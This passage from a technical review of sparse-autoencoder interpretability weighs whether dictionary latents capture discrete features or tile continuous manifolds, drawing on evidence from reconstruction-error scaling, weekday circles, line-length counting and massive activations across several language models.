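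Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may express the same underlying features along different directions. The matches partly support this, because they show that these latents aren't accidents of a single model. But both dictionaries learned from largely the same texts, and any method that groups texts by subject might find the texts about milkvetch. Comparing k-means clusters from the two models would show how much of the agreement comes from the texts alone.

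Latents from two models could also match if they were tiles, each covering one piece of a continuous range. Suppose both models represent the same line of values, and each dictionary cuts it into the same number of equal pieces, starting at a random point. If the pieces within a dictionary don't overlap and each is rarely active, the correlation between two latents is roughly the share of their inputs that they have in common. On average, 60 per cent of the pieces would have a match with a correlation of 0.7 or above. The figure would be 20 per cent for square pieces of a plane and 5 per cent for cubes in three dimensions. Real tilings would probably agree less, because their pieces would differ in size and shape, but a match rate of 8 per cent doesn't rule out tiles.

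### From a specific latent to a separate feature

All these counts rely on the inference that a latent with a specific meaning corresponds to a separate feature of the network. But a latent's meaning may be less specific than its label suggests, because people often name latents after the inputs that activate them most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic's researchers examined whether latents also miss text that fits their labels, by asking Claude to find text on a given subject and checking whether the matching latent was active. They found that the labels didn't describe the latents perfectly, and that several latents together sometimes seemed to represent a broad topic.

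An accurate label doesn't show that a latent is a discrete feature, because a latent that covers one part of a manifold also has a specific meaning. For example, Peng and colleagues used hex codes, which specify colours for web pages, to find eight colour latents in the Gemini dictionary. The same latents also respond to colours in texts in several languages and in paintings that were not in the dictionary's training data. By the usual standards, these latents are excellent because their meanings are clear and general. But hue varies continuously, and a wider dictionary might divide the same circle of hues into sixteen equally clear colours. A count based on meaning would then rise from eight to sixteen, although the network would have no more features.

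The same applies to any feature manifold, since it contains infinitely many meaningful directions, as Olah observed. A researcher could keep finding new, interpretable latents forever but could not use their count to estimate how many features the network has.

Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. They also report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Changing a latent and observing the output gives stronger evidence that the network uses the latent's direction. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a latent that was active on the names of functions that add numbers. When the researchers set its activation to a high value, the model output 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

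This shows that the direction affects what the model computes, and it is hard to think of meaningful steps between addition and multiplication. The same test would be less informative for colours, because strengthening a latent for orange could make a model describe something as orange whether orange is a separate feature or a point on a circle. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence of a discrete feature when there is also a reason to expect no intermediate values, as with arithmetic operations, chemical elements or individual people.

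For named things, a researcher can also check whether the latent is more than a combination of broader ones. If the model knows a particular coffee shop, for example, they could subtract the contributions of the latents for cafés, San Francisco and the neighbourhood, and see whether the remainder identifies the shop in different contexts. If it does, the model represents something specific to that shop. If no latent covers that information, it must be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

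## What the unexplained part of the activations shows

Anything that a dictionary fails to represent ends up in its reconstruction error. This includes features too rare to have a latent, curves that the latents cover too coarsely, dense signals that don't fit a sparse code, and encoder mistakes. A single error measurement can't separate these causes, so researchers have studied how the error changes with dictionary width, how well they can predict it from the activation, and how it differs between layers.

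### A power law with a floor

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. They divided the squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation, so an error of 0.2 means that 20 per cent of the variance is unexplained. For a fixed number of active latents k, the error followed

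error = A·N^(−α) + B

where N is the width. The first term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider, at a rate set by α, while the floor B stays. This α is not the one that Michaud and colleagues use for s − 1, which describes how fast feature frequencies fall.

A, α and B all depend on k. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives these values, with the last column far beyond any width they tested:

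| Active latents (k) | α | Floor B | Error with 1 million latents | Error with 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 20% | 36% | 25% |
| 128 | 0.22 | 18% | 28% | 20% |

With k = 32, halving the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. OpenAI suggested in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. By the fitted formula, an autoencoder with a trillion latents and k = 128 would still leave 18 per cent of the variance unexplained, so rare features alone wouldn't account for the error.

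But the floor, B, is not a proven limit, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything even with k = 1, as Gao and colleagues point out. B therefore represents error that falls too slowly to notice at the widths tested. They suggested that some of the activation might be unstructured noise, and trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise to see how quickly the error would fall with width. The exponent was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 small, whose activations also have 768 dimensions. At 0.04, widening the autoencoder from 16,000 latents to a million removes only about 15 per cent of the error, so the error could easily look constant.

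The evidence for a floor can also rest on small differences. In their study of dark matter, Engels and colleagues fitted the error for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708·N^(−0.317), where N is the number of latents. The fitted error falls from 31 per cent at 16,000 latents to 22 per cent at a million. A power law with no floor, drawn through the same two endpoints, differs from this curve by only about one percentage point in between. But at a billion latents, the error would be 19 per cent with the floor and 12 per cent without it.

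### What a floor would mean under each reading

If every activation were a sparse sum of atoms, and k were at least the number of atoms on each input, a wide enough dictionary could bring the error to zero. So if the discrete reading is right but the error levels off above zero as the dictionary widens, then k is too low, training failed to find the atoms, or activations also contain something other than atoms.

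Under the manifold reading, the error doesn't need to have a floor either, because finer tiles keep reducing it. For curved sheets, the error falls roughly as N^(−4/d), so a manifold with d = 100 dimensions has an exponent of 0.04, the same as the Gaussian noise. A high-dimensional curved manifold and pure noise could therefore both produce what looks like a floor. Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't establish a non-zero floor.

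The exponent α is just as ambiguous. In the model of how latents are divided between features, α would equal s − 1 if all features were discrete, or the tiling exponent β if a fixed share of the latents went to a few common manifolds. With k = 50, the GPT-4 formula gives α = 0.18, which could mean s = 1.18 in the first case or β = 0.18 in the second.

Raising k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 lowers the floor by only 11 per cent. If the floor consisted of equally strong components and each of the 96 extra latents removed one, the floor would have to contain about 860 components on a typical input for the drop to be this small. This crude estimate suggests that the floor comes from many weak components at once, not from a few atoms that a slightly higher k would reach.

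Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider autoencoders to reach the same error at the same k, and that α is lower for them. Larger models may have more features or manifolds with more dimensions, and either would produce this pattern.

### Splitting the error into a linear and a nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues tried to learn more from the error by checking how much of it they could predict. They used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proceeded as follows:

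1. Run the language model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discard the early tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This leaves about 247,000 activations.
2. Subtract the autoencoder's reconstruction from each activation x to get the error vector e.
3. On 150,000 of the activations, find the matrix and constant offset that best predict e from x.
4. On the remaining activations, call this prediction the linear error and the rest of e the nonlinear error.

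They also fitted a separate linear prediction of the error's squared length. It explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation, so the activation itself largely shows how badly the autoencoder will do. The prediction of the error vector explained between 15 and 72 per cent, and less for autoencoders with more latents or more active latents. (Shi and colleagues caution that this figure averages the scores of the separate coordinates, so it isn't exactly a share of the total error.)

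Features missing from the dictionary can make the autoencoder's error linearly predictable from the activation x. If a missing feature has its own direction, at right angles to everything else, the error along that direction is the component of x there, which is a linear function of x. Encoder mistakes are not linear in x, because a latent switches on at a threshold. Engels and colleagues therefore proposed that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of mistakes that the autoencoder introduces.

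In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed sparsity, while the linear error shrank. In layer 20 of the 9B model, each error was roughly 16 per cent of the variance at 16,000 latents. The linear error would fall to about 6 per cent at a million latents, according to the fitted curve. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, although those layers had fewer autoencoders to compare.

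The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer features that an autoencoder could learn. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest, and the autoencoder still found some structure in the nonlinear error, explaining 41 per cent of its variance. The language model also uses the nonlinear part, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

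They also tested whether a better encoder would help, by keeping the dictionary's directions and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which chooses latents step by step. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The one-step encoder is therefore probably not the main cause of the nonlinear part, although the directions were trained with that encoder and might work less well with gradient pursuit.

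### What the split can distinguish

We can't distinguish curves from discrete features by splitting a dictionary's error into linear and nonlinear parts. Suppose the dictionary misses a share m of the variance, and its error is spread over the same directions as the activation and uncorrelated with the reconstruction. The best linear prediction of the error is then m times the activation. This prediction explains a share m of the error's variance, which leaves m(1 − m) of the total variance as nonlinear error, whether the features are curves or discrete.

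This formula applies to a circle covered by evenly spaced tiles, one of which is active at a time. Eight tiles leave 5 per cent of the variance unexplained on average, and only 5 per cent of that error is linear. But the formula applies equally to rare discrete features that share their dimensions with common ones. If a dictionary represents the common features perfectly and misses rare ones that hold 30 per cent of the variance, the test counts 21 per cent of the variance as nonlinear error, although the encoder made no mistakes and the data contain no curves.

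This probably explains a failure that Engels and colleagues report in an appendix. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and simulated an autoencoder by leaving out some of the directions. With no noise added, the nonlinear error should have stayed at zero. Instead, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together formed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, as the formula m(1 − m) predicts. The test worked much better when they built the data from the latents of a real autoencoder, whose directions are less random. The estimated nonlinear error then correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstruction.

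The linear part is therefore best understood as error along directions that the dictionary neglects, and the nonlinear part as error along directions that it covers incompletely. On this interpretation, widening the Gemma dictionaries mainly added directions that the smaller ones had neglected. If most of the improvement had come from refining tiles that were already fine, the nonlinear part should have shrunk instead. This is some evidence against fine tiling as the main source of the improvement, but it doesn't show what most of the new latents do, because thousands of them could subdivide a manifold and barely change the error. The neglected directions could also belong to manifolds that the smaller dictionaries didn't cover.

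*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies this test to autoencoders trained on a single domain. Its hypothesis is that much of the error comes from linear features the autoencoder hasn't learned. That fits Muhamed and colleagues' finding that further training on physics text helps an autoencoder represent rare physics terms, but the linear error could also include dense signals.

### How error falls in different layers of Gemma

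Zaher and colleagues asked why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. They used all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the main activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 68 layers in total. For each layer, they calculated the exponent that describes how fast error falls with autoencoder width at about 50 active latents, and compared it with the geometry of the activations.

They mainly estimated the number of dimensions and the curvature, using a separate set of 50,000 activations per layer. To estimate the number of dimensions, they compared the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. To estimate curvature, they took a point's 30 nearest neighbours, found the few directions in which these varied most, and measured the share of variation outside those directions. They repeated this with 200 neighbours.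 On a smooth curved surface, that share grows because a wider neighbourhood bends further away from a flat approximation.

This measure of curvature accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the exponent between layers in the 9B model and 98 per cent in the 2B model. Error fell more slowly with width in layers with higher curvature. A formula fitted on one model also predicted the other's exponents well.

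Curvature and dimension both change steadily with depth, so they might predict the exponent only because they indicate a layer's position. Zaher and colleagues checked this by leaving out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layer on either side, and predicting the exponents in the missing block. The table gives the R² of these predictions, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average:

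| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth, the best of the depth formulas | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometry had an advantage because its measurements came from the missing layers themselves, while the depth formulas had to extrapolate into the missing block. Its success still shows that the measurements contain information about each layer. But after the researchers removed a flexible trend with depth from the exponents, dimension and curvature couldn't predict the remaining differences between layers.

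The exponents are also rough, because most layers had only two widths available: 16,000 and either 65,000 or 128,000. At those layers, the exponent is the slope of a line between two points, which isn't enough to distinguish a slow decline from a fast decline towards a floor. Only six layers had enough widths to estimate a floor. At the three in the 2B model, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 when the fit had no floor, but only from 0.38 to 0.40 when it included one. Curvature therefore seems to go with a higher floor, not a slower approach to it, which agrees with the experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds.

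In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. This is weak evidence, because with only three layers in each model, the floors would follow that order in both models by chance one time in 36.

The wider Gemma Scope autoencoders also received too little extra training for their width. Zaher and colleagues estimate from the results of Gao and colleagues that those with a million latents got about a quarter of the training they needed to converge. By the same rule, those with 128,000 latents got about half. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider autoencoder had a larger error than the narrower one. Undertraining wide autoencoders makes error seem to level off as width increases. If layers with complex activations also take longer to learn, undertraining could produce some of the link between curvature and the exponent.

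### Whether discrete features would look curved

Sums of many discrete features would probably raise both geometric estimates. If each input contains K independent features of varying strength, inputs with the same active features fill a flat K-dimensional region. With only 50,000 samples, few neighbours would share all their active features, so they would differ in many unrelated directions. This would make the distances between them more alike and raise the estimated dimension further.

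The curvature estimate can also be high when nothing is curved. Suppose each neighbour of a point differs from it by one extra feature, and these features are equally strong and at right angles to each other. If we keep the 20 directions with the most variation, they miss a third of the variation among 30 neighbours and 90 per cent among 200. Keeping 20 is realistic, because Zaher and colleagues estimated about 15 to 26 dimensions at the six layers with floors. The method infers curvature from the increase in missed variation, so its estimate would be high. High-dimensional noise would have a similar effect, because each additional neighbour adds a new direction.

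The discrete reading can therefore also account for the Gemma results. Layers with a larger number of rare features would have a higher estimated dimension and curvature, and a dictionary of a given width would miss more of those features. The synthetic experiment doesn't rule this out, because it tested only smooth manifolds. A useful control would apply the same estimators to activations built from planted atoms, such as those of Peng and colleagues. If layers of discrete features with realistic frequencies didn't reach the curvature measured in Gemma, the case for manifolds would be much stronger.

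### One direction can hide most of the error

All these comparisons rely on unexplained variance being a fair measure of what a dictionary misses. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it can be extremely misleading. Language models often produce a few huge values, called massive activations, on certain tokens, so a single direction can hold most of the variance in a layer. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, that direction's share ranged from 70 to 99.9 per cent.

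Autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which makes the overall error look tiny. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the error on everything else is larger than the reported error by a factor of about

1/(1 − w)

The factor is about 33 for GPT-2, where w is 0.97, and about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance but leave 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

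This matters most when comparing layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the direction holds about 94 per cent of the variance in a middle layer but only 11 per cent in the last. If an autoencoder missed 20 per cent of the remaining variance in both layers, its reported error would be 1.2 per cent in the middle layer and 18 per cent in the last.

This problem has little effect on the Gemma studies, because in the Gemma Scope autoencoders the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the reported error. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length, which also largely removes the effect. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported error. In Qwen Scope it is about 99 times the reported error, but the difference nearly disappears when extreme activations are excluded, as they were in its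 training.

The dominant direction also causes splitting that neither reading describes, because the direction is neither curved nor a collection of specific concepts. One latent could represent it, but TopK autoencoders usually spread it over many latents that each point partly along it, with their other components cancelling out. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents per dictionary, and different training runs produced different ones. In GPT-2, doubling the dictionary's width left the typical number at 64, so this isn't a source of endless splitting.

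These latents also waste capacity. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least partly along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same width and k, this lowered the error on the rest of the activations by 34 per cent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. About a third of that error in Qwen therefore came from how the autoencoder handled this one direction, not from rare features or curvature.

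Sparse autoencoders can represent some dense signals with just two latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies Gemma Scope latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some of them form pairs that point in opposite directions along the dominant direction. Such a pair can represent a quantity that takes both positive and negative values, so a dense signal doesn't necessarily end up in the reconstruction error.

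### What published figures for dark matter measure

Shi and colleagues collected published figures for dark matter and found that they measure different things. The table combines their examples with results from the other studies:

| What the figure measures | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance left unexplained | Claude 3 Sonnet, at three widths | At most 35% | Shi and colleagues |
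| Activation variance left at unlimited width, by extrapolation | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 18.6% | Engels and colleagues |
| Variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction | Qwen-2.5-7B | 33% | Delisle and Tan |
| Influence on the output that passes through the error | An 18-layer model | 39% | Shi and colleagues |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% | Shi and colleagues |
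| Performance when the reconstruction replaces the activation | GPT-4, 16 million latents | Like a model trained with 10% of the compute | Gao and colleagues |

These figures cannot be converted into one another. The 39 per cent comes from tracing paths through a network of latents and adding up the influence of those that pass through an error term. In the same model, separate dictionaries for each layer gave 63 per cent, and dictionaries that span several layers gave 39. The spanning dictionaries also shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, which may explain part of the drop, since shorter paths have fewer chances to include an error term. The figure for prompts rests on the researchers' own judgement of whether an explanation was satisfying.

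The same autoencoder can look much better or worse depending on the measure. The GPT-4 autoencoder in the last row scores 98.2 per cent on a common test of how well the model performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The test's baseline is the model with that activation set to zero, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well.

Olah uses "dark matter" to mean features too rare to find. Even a very large number of them could add too little to the average error to produce a noticeable floor, so a low error wouldn't show that a dictionary contains every dangerous feature.

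### Telling the causes apart

Rare features are a good explanation for the error that wider dictionaries remove. In the Gemma 9B layer, wider dictionaries remove about nine of the 31 percentage points of error left at 16,000 latents, mainly by improving on directions that the smaller dictionaries captured poorly. Rare features explain less well the error that seems to remain at any width, unless feature frequencies fall so slowly that even the widest dictionaries tested have captured few of the rare features.

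The gains from removing Qwen's dominant direction show that imperfect training contributes to the levelling-off, but how much it contributes varies greatly between models. A better encoder helped only slightly in Gemma. Training wide autoencoders to convergence would show how much of the levelling-off remains and make the fitted floors easier to trust.

Curvature and dense structure are the hardest to tell apart. Both leave an error that falls slowly as the dictionary widens, both can involve more dimensions than there are active latents, and either would affect the available estimate of curvature. The error measurements therefore give little specific support to the manifold interpretation. They are evidence against the simplest discrete picture, in which each activation is a sum of a few atoms and a wide enough dictionary recovers them all.

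A more specific test would take a single quantity that the network represents along a known curve, such as temperature, and measure the error within that curve's subspace as the dictionary gets wider. If the dictionary tiles the curve, the error should be smallest near each latent's direction and largest halfway between neighbours, and the gaps between latents should shrink as width increases. If a few latents capture the subspace, this pattern should be absent, and extra latents shouldn't reduce the error there.

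## Curved structures found inside trained models

Researchers have found ordered curves in several models by varying one quantity in the input, such as a date or a temperature, and plotting the activations directly. Such a curve can explain endless splitting only if wider dictionaries keep dividing it more finely. It counts as a single continuous feature only if the network uses the values between those the latents represent.

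### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded features whose parts vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, and sets of values that have their own directions and never occur together, such as dog breeds. They grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by direction, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results in two dimensions. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

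To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 125, and both got about 60 per cent of the weekday questions right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and his co-authors then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried the plane they had found by clustering latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, it worked almost as well as a plane fitted to the task, and when they applied both planes to layer 6, it worked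 much better than the fitted one. The model therefore uses the plane they found from the latents.

The model could read the day from this plane even if only seven points in it had meaning. Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with none in between. They looked for intermediate values using phrases such as "very early on Monday", which moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues later found that such shifts were small and didn't affect the hour Llama predicted.

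Gupta and her co-authors also checked whether ordinary text fills the gaps. They took about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and found that the activations for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the final weekday with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which removes any shift the context causes for all days alike. The scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

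The weekday circle is therefore a real arrangement that affects the model's answers, but it is a poor example of a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle to do calculations with that concept.

### How a model counts the characters in a line

Line length can take many more values than the day of the week. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them learns to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, lines can have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" wouldn't, so the model should predict a line break if the next word is "aluminum". The model's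 input contains only token numbers, so it has to learn how many characters each token has.

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for latents whose activity depended on the number of characters so far in the line. Their dictionary had 10 million latents and described several layers together. They found ten such latents, each active over a different range of counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two latents were active, and the ranges became wider as the count increased.

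The average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Each latent is inactive on most of the curve, so they tile it. Their number alone would also fit subspace capture, because capturing six dimensions takes between 7 and 12 latents when their strengths can't be negative.

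The paper also explains why the curve bends. If the counts lay along a straight line, the model would need either very large activations for long lines or very small steps between neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through only six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable without very large activations. As a side effect, the similarity between two counts rises and falls as the distance between them grows, so counts that are far apart can be more alike than counts at a medium distance.

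The model uses the curve in several steps. Most of the work happens in attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the number and length of the tokens since the last line break. Each head in the first layer contributes almost a straight line, and their sum is curved.
2. The tokens that mark line breaks carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end.
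3. Another head compares the two curves. It rotates one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and it therefore responds strongly when the current line is nearly full.
4. Several such heads use different offsets. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but their combined output gives the number remaining.
5. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary at right angles to each other. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't.

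The best-matching counts and line widths have a cosine of only about 0.25 in the original activations, but close to 1 after the rotation in step 3. The same rotation works for every line width, which is hard to explain if the model treats each range of counts as a separate feature. One could still describe the rotation as a table of interactions between latents, but the table would have to contain the same offset throughout.

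The researchers also intervened on the model's character count. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter the line-break prediction.

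Their account of the mechanism also led them to a way to disrupt it. In records of source code changes, the characters "@@" can mark where counting should begin. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt disrupted the prediction even though the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

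### The count in dictionaries of different sizes

The count is the clearest case of a manifold that a network uses, so it is a good place to look for endless tiling. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares three dictionaries of different sizes and finds that their latents cover very similar ranges, which widen gradually in all three. The paper suggests that the start of the line, where the count is close to zero, fixes the position of the first latent and therefore of the rest. It concludes that the runaway tiling described by Michaud and colleagues doesn't occur here.

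The allocation model predicts little tiling for a smooth curve. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, doubling the number of tiles reduces the squared error about sixteenfold, so β is about 4. With s = 1.2, a dictionary ten times as wide would assign only about 1.7 times as many latents to the curve. The small β values that make tiling a problem came from hollow spheres with six or more dimensions, which are very different from a line count.

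The researchers found some splitting. Three latents covered roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at any line width, another mainly in wide texts, and a third mainly near the end of a line. These latents combine the character count with a second quantity rather than dividing the count more finely. This is closer to the splitting that can arise when a dictionary gives combinations of features their own latents.

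Peng and colleagues treated latents that persist in wider dictionaries as evidence for discrete, atomic features. The count latents seem to persist too, although together they describe a curve with 150 distinguishable positions. Persistence therefore doesn't show that a latent is a separate feature, and latents on a manifold won't necessarily keep splitting.

### Years, temperatures and colours in Llama

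Bhalla and colleagues studied a wider range of quantities in layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 900 colour codes, 199 years, 150 temperatures and 99 ages, as well as days, places, sentence length, formality and political leaning. They put most of these into fixed sentences such as "They are 40 years old." The days formed a circle, the years a helix, and the colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

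They trained five types of autoencoder on this layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Three were TopK, JumpReLU, and ReLU with an L1 penalty. The fourth, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each input. The fifth, Matryoshka, arranges its latents in nested groups.

To test for subspace capture, the researchers added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation in a manifold. On average, the explained variation kept rising well after there were more latents than dimensions. Some excess is unavoidable, since exact capture can take two latents per dimension. But individual latents also covered limited regions that overlapped heavily, a mixed pattern the researchers call dilution.

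The latents for years show how hard such a pattern can be to classify. Some responded to a decade or a range of years, while others responded to the final digit and so activated every ten years. Llama 3's tokeniser splits a year such as 1994 into "199" and "4", and the researchers recorded the activation on the last token. A final-digit latent may therefore respond mainly to the token "4", which is a discrete feature. The helix could then combine ten separate digits with a gradual change from decade to decade, so neither a continuous manifold nor a set of discrete features would fully describe it.

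The regions also depended on the type of autoencoder. TopK latents divided the weekday plane by angle, like slices of a cake, while latents trained with an L1 penalty had straight boundaries. This fits the suggestion that TopK dictionaries may not show the early plateau in tiling that Michaud and colleagues found with ReLU and JumpReLU.

The researchers found that the latents' directions agreed only weakly across dictionaries, but their activity on points from a single manifold agreed much more strongly. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces were more reproducible across training runs than the latents within them.

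Bhalla and her co-authors also changed activations to see whether the geometry affects the output. For each quantity, they divided the range into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved in small steps from one average to the next. They tracked the probabilities of related words, such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" for temperature and colour names for colour, and found that these changed smoothly as the activation moved.

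But they saw the same smooth change at layer 19 between Wednesday and Thursday. When Gupta and colleagues later intervened at an earlier layer of the same model, they found steps between those two days instead. The smooth change at layer 19 is therefore weak evidence of a continuous feature for temperature or colour.

The researchers had chosen all of these quantities in advance. To look for others, they used the Ising method they had tested on synthetic data to group the latents of a BatchTopK dictionary by when the latents were active. The groups included temperature, colour and political leaning. One group was new to them and formed a scale of uncertainty in scientific text, reflecting how much measurement error or imprecision a passage describes. Uncertainty comes in degrees, so this scale is a natural candidate for a continuous feature. Finding out whether Llama uses it would require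 an intervention, though, because the arrangement of the latents doesn't establish that by itself.

### Few latents have near-identical neighbours

If a dictionary tiles a curve with very many latents, neighbouring latents must point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by calculating the cosine between each latent and the one most similar to it. The values were clearly higher than for random directions, but few were close to 1. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97.

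Michaud and his co-authors examined these pairs more closely in one autoencoder with about 262,000 latents. One latent in each pair was dead, meaning that it never activated across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a curve between them. Many of the latents that were still active responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and his co-authors speculate that the autoencoder may have begun to tile a manifold there during training, until the sparsity penalty eliminated one latent of each pair.

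The result was different for Inception-v1, a model that classifies photographs. In an autoencoder with 7,680 latents trained on its activations, a meaningful fraction of latents had a very similar neighbour. These latents could be tiling a manifold, but they could also be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

The neighbour test can detect only very fine tiling of simple shapes. Ten evenly spaced latents on a circle have a cosine of 0.81 with their neighbours, and it takes 26 to get above 0.97, so the test would probably miss the ten latents for line length. A sphere in eight dimensions has room for more than 130,000 latents without any two having a cosine above 0.97. The Gemma Scope result therefore rules out large numbers of latents crowded along circles and similar curves, but not tiling of the high-dimensional manifolds that could absorb the most latents.

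Bhalla and colleagues object that direction similarity is also a poor guide to which latents share a manifold, since those latents may be perpendicular. They compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate the three groups. The Ising couplings separated them well, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is.

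Nine latents are a small sample, and Engels et al. had found their circles by clustering directions. So similar directions can reveal some manifolds, but finding no similar directions is weak evidence that there are no manifolds.

### Positions in a model of 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence that one model of 3D shapes doesn't represent the position of a point continuously, even though position is itself continuous. They studied Dora-VAE, which compresses a 3D object into a set of vectors, one for each of 4,096 sampled points, and then reconstructs the object. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on these vectors, using 53,000 objects. It had 512 latents, of which eight were active on each vector on average.

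Most latents responded to position along one axis, but they were active only in certain stripes instead of growing steadily stronger along it. When the researchers gradually removed one latent's contribution, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere without sliding across the space between. When they replaced one latent with another that responded to a different region, the affected parts moved to that region and kept their local shape.

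Miao and colleagues then measured 848,000 removals of latents, each made in steps of 5 per cent. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, rose quickly, then levelled off. The rise was sharpest for the latents with the largest effect. The researchers conclude that the model's features behave like switches. They suggest that training favours this behaviour because a feature's direction receives a strong training signal only when the feature is strongly present.

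The stripes are still consistent with a manifold, because tiling a continuous range produces latents that each cover one region of it. The latents for line length look much the same. The model also receives each point's position as a positional encoding, usually a set of waves of different lengths, and these waves could produce repeating stripes.

The jumps are more interesting, but they also have a simpler explanation. Removing one tile moves an activation off the curve rather than along it, to a place that may not correspond to any position, and the decoder's response there needn't be gradual. The decoder also has to determine whether each location is inside or outside the object, and a nearly yes-or-no output can change suddenly even if the quantity behind it changes smoothly.

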